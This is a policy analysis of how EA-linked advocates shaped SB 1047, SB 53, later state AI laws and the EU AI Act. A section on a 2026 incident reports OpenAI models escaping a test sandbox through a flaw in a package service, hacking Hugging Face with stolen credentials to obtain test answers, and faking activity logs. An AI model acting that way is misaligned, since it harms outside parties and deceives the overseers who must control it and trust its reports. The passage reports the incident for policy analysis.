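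The newsletter From the New World, which opposed the bill, wrongly said that Wiener had merely renamed the Frontier Model Division the Board of Frontier Models. The June version already had both bodies, with the board supervising the division. The board did survive, and it grew from five members to nine.

### Supporters and their reasons

When Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, he expected people to shout at him. He told Semafor that they hadn't, and that more people seemed angry about his bill to limit the speed of cars. Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that by July Wiener was comparing the two sides to the rival gangs in *West Side Story*.

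The earliest organised support came largely from the AI safety community. At least a dozen of the 39 registered supporters listed in the June committee analysis were AI safety groups, including Redwood Research and the MATS training programme, both EA-funded. The list also includes the California branch of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and the Latino Community Foundation.

The bill's most prominent scientific supporters were Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives their reasons. Bengio thought systems above a certain level of capability could endanger democracy and public safety, so they needed proper testing. Hinton said nobody, himself included, had foreseen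 how far AI would progress, and he wanted "legislation with real teeth".

By September the coalition was much wider. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024) lists as supporters the state's labour federation, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies. Not all of them were worried about catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten describes SAG-AFTRA's letter to the governor as mainly about AI copying actors' voices and taking their jobs, which the bill did not address. Elon Musk also backed the bill, although he owns an AI company, xAI. Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, may have helped persuade him.

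Anthropic was neutral on the bill at first and offered to support it if Wiener amended it. After the August changes, Anthropic called the bill good on balance, according to the sponsors' statement. Astral Codex Ten describes this as support, which somewhat overstates Anthropic's position.

### Opponents and their reasons

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, said that the bill's requirements were vague, that developers would be liable for misuse they couldn't foresee, and that the state should regulate risky uses of AI instead of the technology itself. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, feared that the bill would entrench the largest companies, although three of those companies opposed it.

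The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was probably the most vocal opponent. Some of its allies claimed that the bill would send start-up founders to prison. This was false, since few start-ups spend $100 million training a model, and the bill's penalty for perjury required an intentional lie. The bill no longer included that penalty after August.

The strongest objection concerned open models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote that the shutdown requirement would devastate open-source AI. Astral Codex Ten points out that she had founded a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Li was mistaken about the requirement, which applied only to copies the developer controlled, but the bill's duty of care did extend to modified copies. If Meta released a very capable model and somebody cheaply removed its safeguards and used it to attack a power grid, a court could ask whether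 Meta should have foreseen this. Calvin thought that was right. Opponents thought it would make companies stop releasing their best models, which academics and small firms depend on.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Calvin said he respected, had a more principled objection. According to Calvin, Howard believed that a model's weights are a long list of numbers and that governments should not stop people from publishing numbers. Howard did not deny that the risks could be real, but he thought wide access was a better way to deal with them.

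Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited Li's criticism. She also argued that it was too early for such a law and that the federal government should take the lead. Several other California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill, so the opposition extended beyond investors.

### How opponents used the EA connection

In his article, Ball made the fullest argument that effective altruists were behind the bill. He pointed to the Center for AI Safety's grants from Open Philanthropy and said that many effective altruists wanted to put one company or the government in control of AI. He also traced their relationship with Wiener back to housing policy. Open Philanthropy had given $500,000 to California YIMBY, a group that campaigns for more homebuilding, by the time the group sponsored a Wiener housing bill that became law in 2021.

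The housing link is weak evidence. It shows that Wiener and a big EA funder had an ally in common, but nothing about AI. Ball was wrong to claim that almost everyone outside the movement opposed the bill, since SEIU supported it. From the New World went further and said that the bill served only "AI Doom's billionaire donors".

Ball had a stronger argument about conflicts of interest. While working on the bill, Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, an AI safety company that might have sold compliance services under it. After Pirate Wires reported on the company, he announced that he would divest. Ball also thought that Wiener had relied too much on one community. He compared this with Washington, where senators had heard from more than 150 people with many different views before recommending a cautious approach. His criticism is fair for the early bill but less fair for the final version, which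 included changes sought by committee staff, open-source developers and Anthropic.

### What the polls asked

Both sides used polls, and the results depended heavily on the wording.

| Poll | Commissioned by | Question | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Whether companies should have to test AI models for safety risks | 77% |
| Opponents' poll | California Chamber of Commerce | Described a new state agency and large fines for small start-ups | 28% |
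| Joint poll | Supporters, on wording agreed with opponents | A description both sides considered fair | 62%, with 25% opposed |

The first question left out the costs, and the second wrongly described the bill as covering small start-ups, which were exempt. The third result, reported by Astral Codex Ten, is the best guide to public opinion. It suggests that most Californians liked the idea, but it does not show that they cared enough to punish a governor who rejected it.

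### The votes

The state senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, before the fight became national news. The Assembly passed it on 28 August by 49 to 15, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. The senate approved the amended version the next day by 29 to 9, according to his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, gives slightly different totals of 48 to 16 and 30 to 9, perhaps because California lawmakers can change their votes afterwards if the outcome stays the same.

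Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. The Senate appeared to have the votes, but the Assembly was five short of the 54 it needed, so the decision rested with Newsom.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said that a California-only approach might well be justified. But he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether the system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data.

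The Chamber of Commerce's coalition told the senate in April that smaller models could present much greater risks than large ones. This contradicts Astral Codex Ten's doubt that anyone really thought the bill should have covered small models. In June the coalition also complained that the bill regulated the technology instead of high-risk uses. The coalition got the veto it wanted, and Newsom's veto message made similar versions of both arguments. This similarity doesn't prove that he took them from the coalition, since many academics and European officials also preferred to regulate uses.

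Newsom did not mention effective altruism, its donors or the bill's sponsors in his veto message. He came closest to criticising the movement when he insisted on "empirical evidence and science", which may have been a polite way of calling the feared disasters speculative. Wiener took this to mean that the bill had no empirical basis, and called that absurd. But Newsom also praised the bill's intentions and criticised people who saw no problem to solve, so he was probably not attacking effective altruists.

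Newsom may have had reasons for the veto that he did not give. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry. Astral Codex Ten's sources, who were anonymous and had supported the bill, pointed to the investor Ron Conway, a close ally who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021. They did not show that Conway changed Newsom's mind. There is also no public evidence that anyone persuaded the governor by bringing up effective altruism.

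After the veto, shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the Nasdaq index. Prediction markets had given the bill a 33% chance of becoming law, so if investors had expected the law to cut these companies' value by 3%, the veto should have raised their shares by about 1%. Large companies' shares often move that much in a day for no clear reason. The comparison is evidence against the most alarming predictions of harm to the AI industry, but it can't rule out a modest cost or harm to small private firms.

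### Agenda, text and votes

Effective altruists probably influenced which AI risks California legislators took up. The state would have regulated AI without them, since lawmakers introduced dozens of AI bills that session and Newsom signed more than a dozen, but those bills dealt mostly with current problems such as deepfakes and misinformation. Without San Francisco's AI safety community, Wiener would probably not have written a bill about mass casualties, and no other California legislator seems to have been close to writing one. Effective altruists deserve a large part of the credit or blame, which they share with the lab employees and founders who had the same worries.

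The evidence of influence on the bill's text is stronger than in Britain or Washington, because Calvin acknowledged on the record that his organisation had helped write it. But the bill contained no licensing, strict liability or government testing, which Calvin said many people in AI safety favoured. It then lost its dedicated regulator and most of its penalties for violations that had not yet caused harm.

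There is little evidence about how the sponsors affected the **votes**. They recruited supporters and answered objections, but Wiener was an influential member of a large Democratic majority, and the public seemed to like the idea. No legislator is known to have changed sides because of them. Opposition in the senate grew from one vote to nine while they campaigned, and the governor, whose decision mattered most, vetoed the bill. Their influence shrank once the fight became public, as Belfield's account would predict.

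### What the sponsors learned

The sponsors' statement on the day of the veto contains little self-criticism. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the technology industry's power and money. Wiener regretted that the governor's office had not raised its objections in time to change the bill, but thought the debate had forced the major labs to specify which protections they would accept.

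In August, before he knew the result, Calvin rejected the idea that the campaign was using up a limited supply of political goodwill, and compared it to exercising a muscle. The sponsors had improved the text and gained unexpected allies, such as SEIU. Wiener had needed at least three attempts to pass even a simple bill on car break-ins. Calvin admitted that the opposition had been getting stronger too.

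Astral Codex Ten, which had supported the bill, argued that opponents had ignored every concession, so further weakening would gain nothing, and that the AI safety movement should consider working with unions and the left. Ball urged the movement not to, and proposed breaking the bill into smaller pieces, such as transparency rules, audits and whistleblower protection, and trying to agree on each. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept the transparency rules and whistleblower protection but dropped the audits and the liability for catastrophic harm.

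## SB 53 and the state laws that followed

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics what California should do instead. The leaders of this Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had been one of SB 1047's best-known opponents, which made it hard for critics to dismiss the group as an effective altruist project. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, but that is weak evidence of his views in 2025.

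### The working group's advice

KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025) lists the main ideas in the group's March 2025 draft. Companies would disclose risks, independent parties would evaluate models, the law would protect whistleblowers, and the state would consider a system for reporting harmful models to the government. The final version, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), came out in June. The group called its approach "trust but verify". Companies know far more about their models than officials do, so the group wanted them to reveal what they knew and wanted outsiders to be able to check it. The group cited the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and concealed it.

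The group did not endorse any bill. It described the evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as unclear but growing. SB 1047 had addressed the same dangers. One of the group's co-leaders had opposed SB 1047, but the group accepted much of the bill's account of the risks and recommended milder remedies.

### How SB 53 grew and shrank

Senator Wiener's new bill, SB 53, began with two of the least disputed parts of SB 1047: whistleblower protection and CalCompute, the public computing cluster. California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) recorded no timely opposition in April, and the senate passed the bill by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May. The bill did not yet contain any safety rules, so the vote is poor evidence of support for them.

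Senator Scott Wiener added the new duties to SB 53 in July, three weeks after the working group finished. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents them as an application of the group's recommendations. An Assembly committee then strengthened the bill further by adding yearly independent audits, according to the July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The audits would start in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop.

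Most of the cuts came on 5 September, a week before the final votes. The same committee's September analysis (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) lists 13 ways legislators had narrowed the bill to answer its opponents. Legislators removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took away the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer. They also barred cities and counties from making their own frontier AI rules.

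Wiener's office told the San Francisco Public Press that Anthropic had given technical help and that Wiener had held talks with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. The Assembly passed the bill 57 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed 29 to 8 the next day. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

### What the sponsors did

Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53 from its early, narrow version onwards. Encode and Economic Security California Action had also sponsored SB 1047. Nick Beckstead's Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm as a sponsor.

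In April all three signed a coalition letter arguing that employees would often be the first to know about a dangerous product and that their contracts might stop them from reporting it. Secure AI Project later took the lead in arguing for the expanded bill in writing. In a letter reproduced by the California Senate Rules Committee (2025), it matched the bill to the working group's recommendations one by one. It still praised the attorney general's power to update the bill's scope, a power legislators had just removed, so the sponsors were arguing for a stronger bill than the one that passed.

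SB 53 kept CalCompute, which Economic Security California Action had reportedly contributed to SB 1047. Encode publicly supported the bill. After it was signed, Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice-president for political affairs, told Fortune (2025) that the law was a win for California and for the AI industry as a whole.

This is good evidence that EA-linked people campaigned for the law. It is weaker evidence that they wrote it than Calvin's account is for SB 1047, because nobody has published drafts showing which sponsor proposed which clause.

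### What the law requires

SB 53 sets two tiers of developers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the important duties apply only to large frontier developers.

The law deals with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

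- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. It must also cover risks from models the company uses only internally. The company has to review the framework every year and publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days.

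Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. A smaller developer's report contains basic facts such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outsiders were involved. Normally every three months, it sends the state a separate, non-public summary of the risks from using its models internally.

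Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the reporting rules make the Office of Emergency Services, best known for dealing with fires and earthquakes, an important part of AI governance.

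The law protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of its disclosure rules, but only those whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late amendments that narrowed eligibility. California's general labour law still protects an engineer outside the safety team who reports illegal conduct, but not one who reports a danger that breaks no law. Contractors are also left out, because legislators removed them from the bill's protections in September.

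Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they fail to publish a required document, make a materially false statement about their safety practices, or violate their own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The law also creates a 14-member consortium to design the CalCompute cluster by January 2027, but only if the legislature pays for it.

None of this specifies how safe a model must be. A developer with a weak framework can comply as long as it publishes the framework, follows it and describes it honestly.

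### How much of SB 1047 survived

| Subject | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53 before the September cuts | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | Developers above 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
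| Duty to take reasonable care | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown | Company must be able to shut down copies it controls | Company must disclose whether it can | No requirement |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 15 days, for a narrower set of incidents |
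| Whistleblowers | Employees | Employees and contractors | Employees with safety duties |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training computation cost, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | $10 million | $1 million per violation, with no harm needed |
| Checks on cloud customers | Yes | No | No |
| Updating the rules | State agency could change the computation threshold | Attorney general could redefine covered developers | Technology department advises the legislature |
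| CalCompute | Yes | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 is tougher than the bill Newsom vetoed in one respect, because the attorney general can seek a fine from a company that ignores its own safety framework even if no harm results. But the fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the law's definition of large.

### Why Anthropic backed it and others did not

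Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, saying that it would prefer federal rules but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also had a commercial reason, since a company that already pays for safety testing gains if its competitors can't save money by dropping theirs. In a press release, Senator Scott Wiener noted that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all made voluntary commitments to test their models and adopt safety protocols, and said the bill would create a level playing field based on these commitments.

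OpenAI wrote to Newsom that AI labs should have to comply only with federal standards, according to *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. Andreessen Horowitz suggested that some California bills might violate the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that stops states from unfairly restricting interstate trade. Wiener replied that he had no faith in the federal government to pass meaningful safety rules. These objections to state laws apply to SB 53 however light its duties are, which helps explain why the September cuts did not win over every opponent.

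By 9 September, the senate's analysts had listed 48 organisations supporting the bill and eight business groups opposing it. The supporters included Redwood Research and several other EA-linked groups, but EA funding does not explain the whole coalition, which also included the California Democratic Party, the state's labour federation, Common Sense Media and the University of California.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

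In August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, by then Encode's general counsel. Calvin said publicly in October, after Newsom signed the bill, that OpenAI had demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees.

The subpoena came from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk was trying to stop OpenAI from restructuring as a for-profit company. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the case as a pretext to intimidate its critics and to imply that Musk was behind them. He said Musk did not fund Encode. Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, a small watchdog group that also supported SB 53. He said he had received a sweeping subpoena too, and other nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI's restructuring said the same.

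Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and whether it had coordinated with Musk. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only asked for it to fit with other rules. But Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that the episode didn't "seem great".

Kwon's explanation is reasonable for the questions about Musk, since Encode had taken a side in the case. It is much less convincing for the requests for messages with legislators about a safety bill, which had little to do with OpenAI's corporate structure. Whatever the company intended, a subpoena costs a small nonprofit far more, relative to its budget, than it costs OpenAI. There is no sign that the subpoenas changed a vote on SB 53.

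### Did SB 1047 make SB 53 possible?

The sequence of events suggests that SB 1047's defeat led to SB 53, which could give the earlier bill's supporters some comfort. Newsom created the working group because he had vetoed SB 1047, and Wiener based SB 53's main duties on the group's report. Newsom had also written in his veto message that "safety protocols must be adopted", which put him under some pressure to sign a later bill.

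But the central idea of SB 53 did not depend on SB 1047. In May 2024, four months before the veto, leading companies had promised at an AI summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and the EU was preparing to require similar documents. A California legislator could have proposed turning those promises into law without first losing a fight over liability. Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047, had recommended separate bills on subjects such as transparency. If Wiener had started with a transparency bill, he might have had a law in 2024.

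A transparency bill might also have met the same resistance in 2024 and looked moderate a year later only because people remembered SB 1047. Nobody can test this directly, but Anthropic's endorsement, which referred to the lessons of the earlier bill, gives it some support.

California probably would not have passed SB 53 in 2025 without SB 1047, but frontier developers would probably have been required to publish safety frameworks somewhere within a few years anyway. EA-linked advocates share any credit for SB 53 with their opponents. Li's participation made the working group's advice more acceptable to those who had agreed with her about SB 1047, and Newsom, who vetoed that bill, also convened the group.

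### Results since January 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The largest developers already had safety frameworks, so the main change was that the state could now enforce them. This gives companies some reason to promise less. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels. The institute supported SB 53 and wants stricter rules, and competition could explain the retreat as well as the law could. But SB 53 does nothing to prevent such a retreat, because it enforces companies' promises without setting a minimum standard.

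The first public complaint came in February, when the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with strong hacking abilities, without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework required. OpenAI considered the wording ambiguous and told Nolan (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". Johnston told Fortune (2026) that a breach would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law. The complaint has not led to any known penalty.

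Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had predicted this sort of uncertainty. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

The number of incidents that companies have reported is not public. The public can't obtain the reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and governor an anonymised summary each year, starting on 1 January 2027.

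#### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. According to KQED, OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking skills and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. The models could reach the outside world only through an internal service that downloads software packages. They found an unknown flaw in the service and moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials, looking for the answers to the test. Mission Local reported that 700 agents joined the attack.

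OpenAI did not have to report the hack to California. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

The cuts of September 2025 may have determined whether the break-in had to be reported. Under the July text, losing control of a model was a critical incident if it caused death, injury or damage to "rights in money or property". The final law requires death or bodily injury. Lawyers could argue about whether a break-in damages property in this sense, but the July wording would have given the state grounds to ask for a report.

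KQED and Mission Local also point to an exclusion for safety evaluations, but the exclusion is narrower in the Assembly committee's summary than they suggest. It applies to models that deceive their developer during a test meant to bring out deception, whereas OpenAI was testing for hacking. METR, a research nonprofit that investigated the incident, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so there might be a case for reporting it even under the final law. The state would also have to show that the deception had materially increased catastrophic risk.

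Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right about reporting, since the bill counted the failure of an important safety control as an incident if it raised the risk of critical harm. It is harder to say whether the bill would have prevented the hack. Calvin told Mission Local that mandatory audits and a duty to take further precautions would have helped. A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have advanced state AI policy by about two years. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing the bill.

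#### California reconsiders

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the hack. In August, OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, asked California to add safeguards to SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*; Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop proposals on independent verification, shutdown controls and wider incident reporting. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. He had also signed two audit laws. SB 813 lets the state approve independent organisations to assess AI systems. Its author, Senator McNerney, traced this approach to the working group's advice. AB 1405 sets up a register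 of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to have an audit (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

On 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended mandatory state standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and authority to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The recommendations go beyond SB 1047, which had neither state-written safety standards nor such a cap. They are not binding, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide what happens to them.

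EA-linked advocates had argued for audits and shutdown controls since 2024, so California had worked-out proposals to return to. The hacks did much more than the advocates to change politicians' minds. People with EA ties are now also involved in how California carries out SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) is a long guide for the officials responsible. Two of its 13 authors were at GovAI, the EA-funded research group, and two others have since moved to Coefficient Giving. One author now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The guide's advisers included Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, so its contributors extended beyond SB 1047's supporters.

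### New York and Illinois

Ziosi and colleagues say that SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. This is only partly true of New York, whose legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, a month before Wiener added safety frameworks to SB 53. Assemblymember Alex Bores, a former Palantir data scientist who later ran for Congress, and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the bill. Encode campaigned for it, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it.

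The original RAISE Act was closer to SB 1047. It would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it much closer to SB 53 before she signed it in December 2025. California's law therefore helped weaken New York's, although it may also have made Hochul more willing to sign.

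New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a financial technology news site, describes the law's main duties in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers must register with the state, publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. Officials should at least learn from registration which companies consider themselves covered.

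Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. California's legislators had removed from SB 53 an audit requirement that would have begun in 2030. Much less is documented about who promoted the Illinois law than about who promoted the other two, so its similarity to what EA-linked groups wanted does not show that they brought it about.

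The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws together because all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same approach in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and sees signs of a consensus. Leading companies had already agreed to the part of the advocates' programme that spread most easily.

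## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

The American state laws mostly hold companies to safety plans that the companies write themselves. In the European Union, the European Commission can demand a developer's documents, test its models, order it to reduce a risk and fine it. These powers come from the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models, which was not in the Commission's original proposal. The Future of Life Institute lobbied for such a chapter from 2021 and often gets credit for its inclusion. The institute denies any affiliation with effective altruism, but Jaan Tallinn is on its board.

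EU laws of this kind begin with a proposal from the European Commission. The Council, which represents national governments, and the elected Parliament each decide what changes they want. The three institutions then negotiate a final text in private meetings called trilogues. Outsiders can compare the published positions, but they rarely learn who suggested a particular sentence in the trilogues.

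### The 2021 proposal and Slovenia's amendment

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by what people would use them for. It banned a few uses, placed heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and left most AI alone. That works for a tool with one purpose, but a language model can write poems or screen applicants. Its developer could say that it had no high-risk purpose, and the duties would then fall on whoever used it for hiring.

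In a position paper published that August, *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*, the Future of Life Institute asked for the Act to cover systems with many possible uses. The paper names Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy had helped to start, among the groups the institute consulted.

In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council's meetings, circulated the first article on general-purpose AI, which was mostly an exemption. Selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring a company under the Act. A customer who built the system into a high-risk product would become the responsible provider, whether or not the system was open source. The institute had got general-purpose AI into the text, but the policy was roughly the opposite of what it wanted.

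Effective altruists who discussed the amendment online at the time disagreed about whether it was good news. One was excited that an important government was considering rules for general AI at all. Another slightly favoured it because having no regulation was better than having the wrong kind and left room for good rules later. A third objected that it exempted the systems that most needed checking, but saw a benefit in creating a category that lawmakers could regulate separately. Others doubted that the article concerned the advanced AI they worried about, or thought a new duty to review the list of high-risk uses every two years mattered just as much. In the most detailed reply, one commenter proposed that developers should watch for customers putting their models to high-risk uses and report unregistered ones to the authorities.

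The participants do not look like a movement carrying out an agreed plan, though this was only one online discussion and the people lobbying in Brussels may have had firmer views.

### The Council's position of December 2022

France took over the chair in 2022 and reversed Slovenia's approach, proposing duties for developers whose general-purpose systems might end up in high-risk uses. The governments agreed on a weaker version on 6 December, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some of the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, but the Commission would decide how later. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* attributes the delay to intense lobbying by large tech companies, which wanted their customers to be responsible instead. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it has a reason to find that lobbying works, but it based much of its research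 on documents it obtained from governments.

Two weeks earlier, Politico had profiled the Future of Life Institute as a lobby group backed by Elon Musk. According to a summary by NEWS.am, an Armenian news site, Politico found that the institute had influenced some of the most disputed parts of the Act, that it had won arguments against Google and Microsoft, and that most people thought it had been effective in Brussels. A parliamentary adviser told Politico that the institute's staff were pragmatic and had legal and technical expertise. Some people worried that it drew attention away from pressing dangers and toward unlikely ones.

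This evidence relies on other people crediting the institute with influence, which is an unreliable measure, but it is better than most evidence of this kind. Parliamentary staff meet many lobbyists and have little reason to flatter one of them. The article also appeared before ChatGPT was released, so nobody was crediting the institute for attention that the chatbot had attracted.

Three months later, *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, concluded that the companies' "lobby blitz" had worked, because both the Council and the Parliament had put off regulating general-purpose AI. This was nearly the opposite of the earlier verdict on who was winning, but the two are compatible. The Council's text was a gain for the institute compared with Slovenia's exemption, and a gain for Google and Microsoft compared with duties that would apply as soon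 as the Act did.

### ChatGPT and Parliament's foundation model rules

Parliament had been debating general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022, and ChatGPT made the debate much more urgent. Parliament's lead negotiators, or rapporteurs, were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. By March 2023 they had proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this would catch many activities that were not risky at all.

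On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published its open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Benifei, Tudorache and ten other members replied with their own letter in April. They found some of the institute's statements alarmist but agreed with its core message and promised rules for very powerful AI. Their reply shows that the drafters of Parliament's text were paying attention to the institute. But the rapporteurs had made their own proposal before the institute's letter appeared, so the letter can't have caused it.

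Critics of effective altruism wanted these models covered too. That April, researchers at the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute and the Mozilla Foundation published a brief with more than 50 signatories. One of the lead authors was Timnit Gebru, who has attacked effective altruism's influence on AI research. They argued that:

- the Act should cover general-purpose AI broadly, and not just chatbots;
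- some harms begin with the choice of training data and the design of the model, so the companies using it can't fix them;
- developers should not be able to escape responsibility with a legal disclaimer.

The Future of Life Institute asked for much the same coverage as Gebru and her co-authors, although the two groups worried about different harms. Gebru's group also warned against endorsing narrow tests that could become a box-ticking exercise, while the institute wanted outside assessments of every general-purpose system.

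Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. It created a category called "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Under a new Article 28b, their developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have to disclose that the output came from AI and summarise the copyrighted material they had trained on. The position was milder than the rapporteurs' plan in March because foundation models would not automatically count as high-risk.

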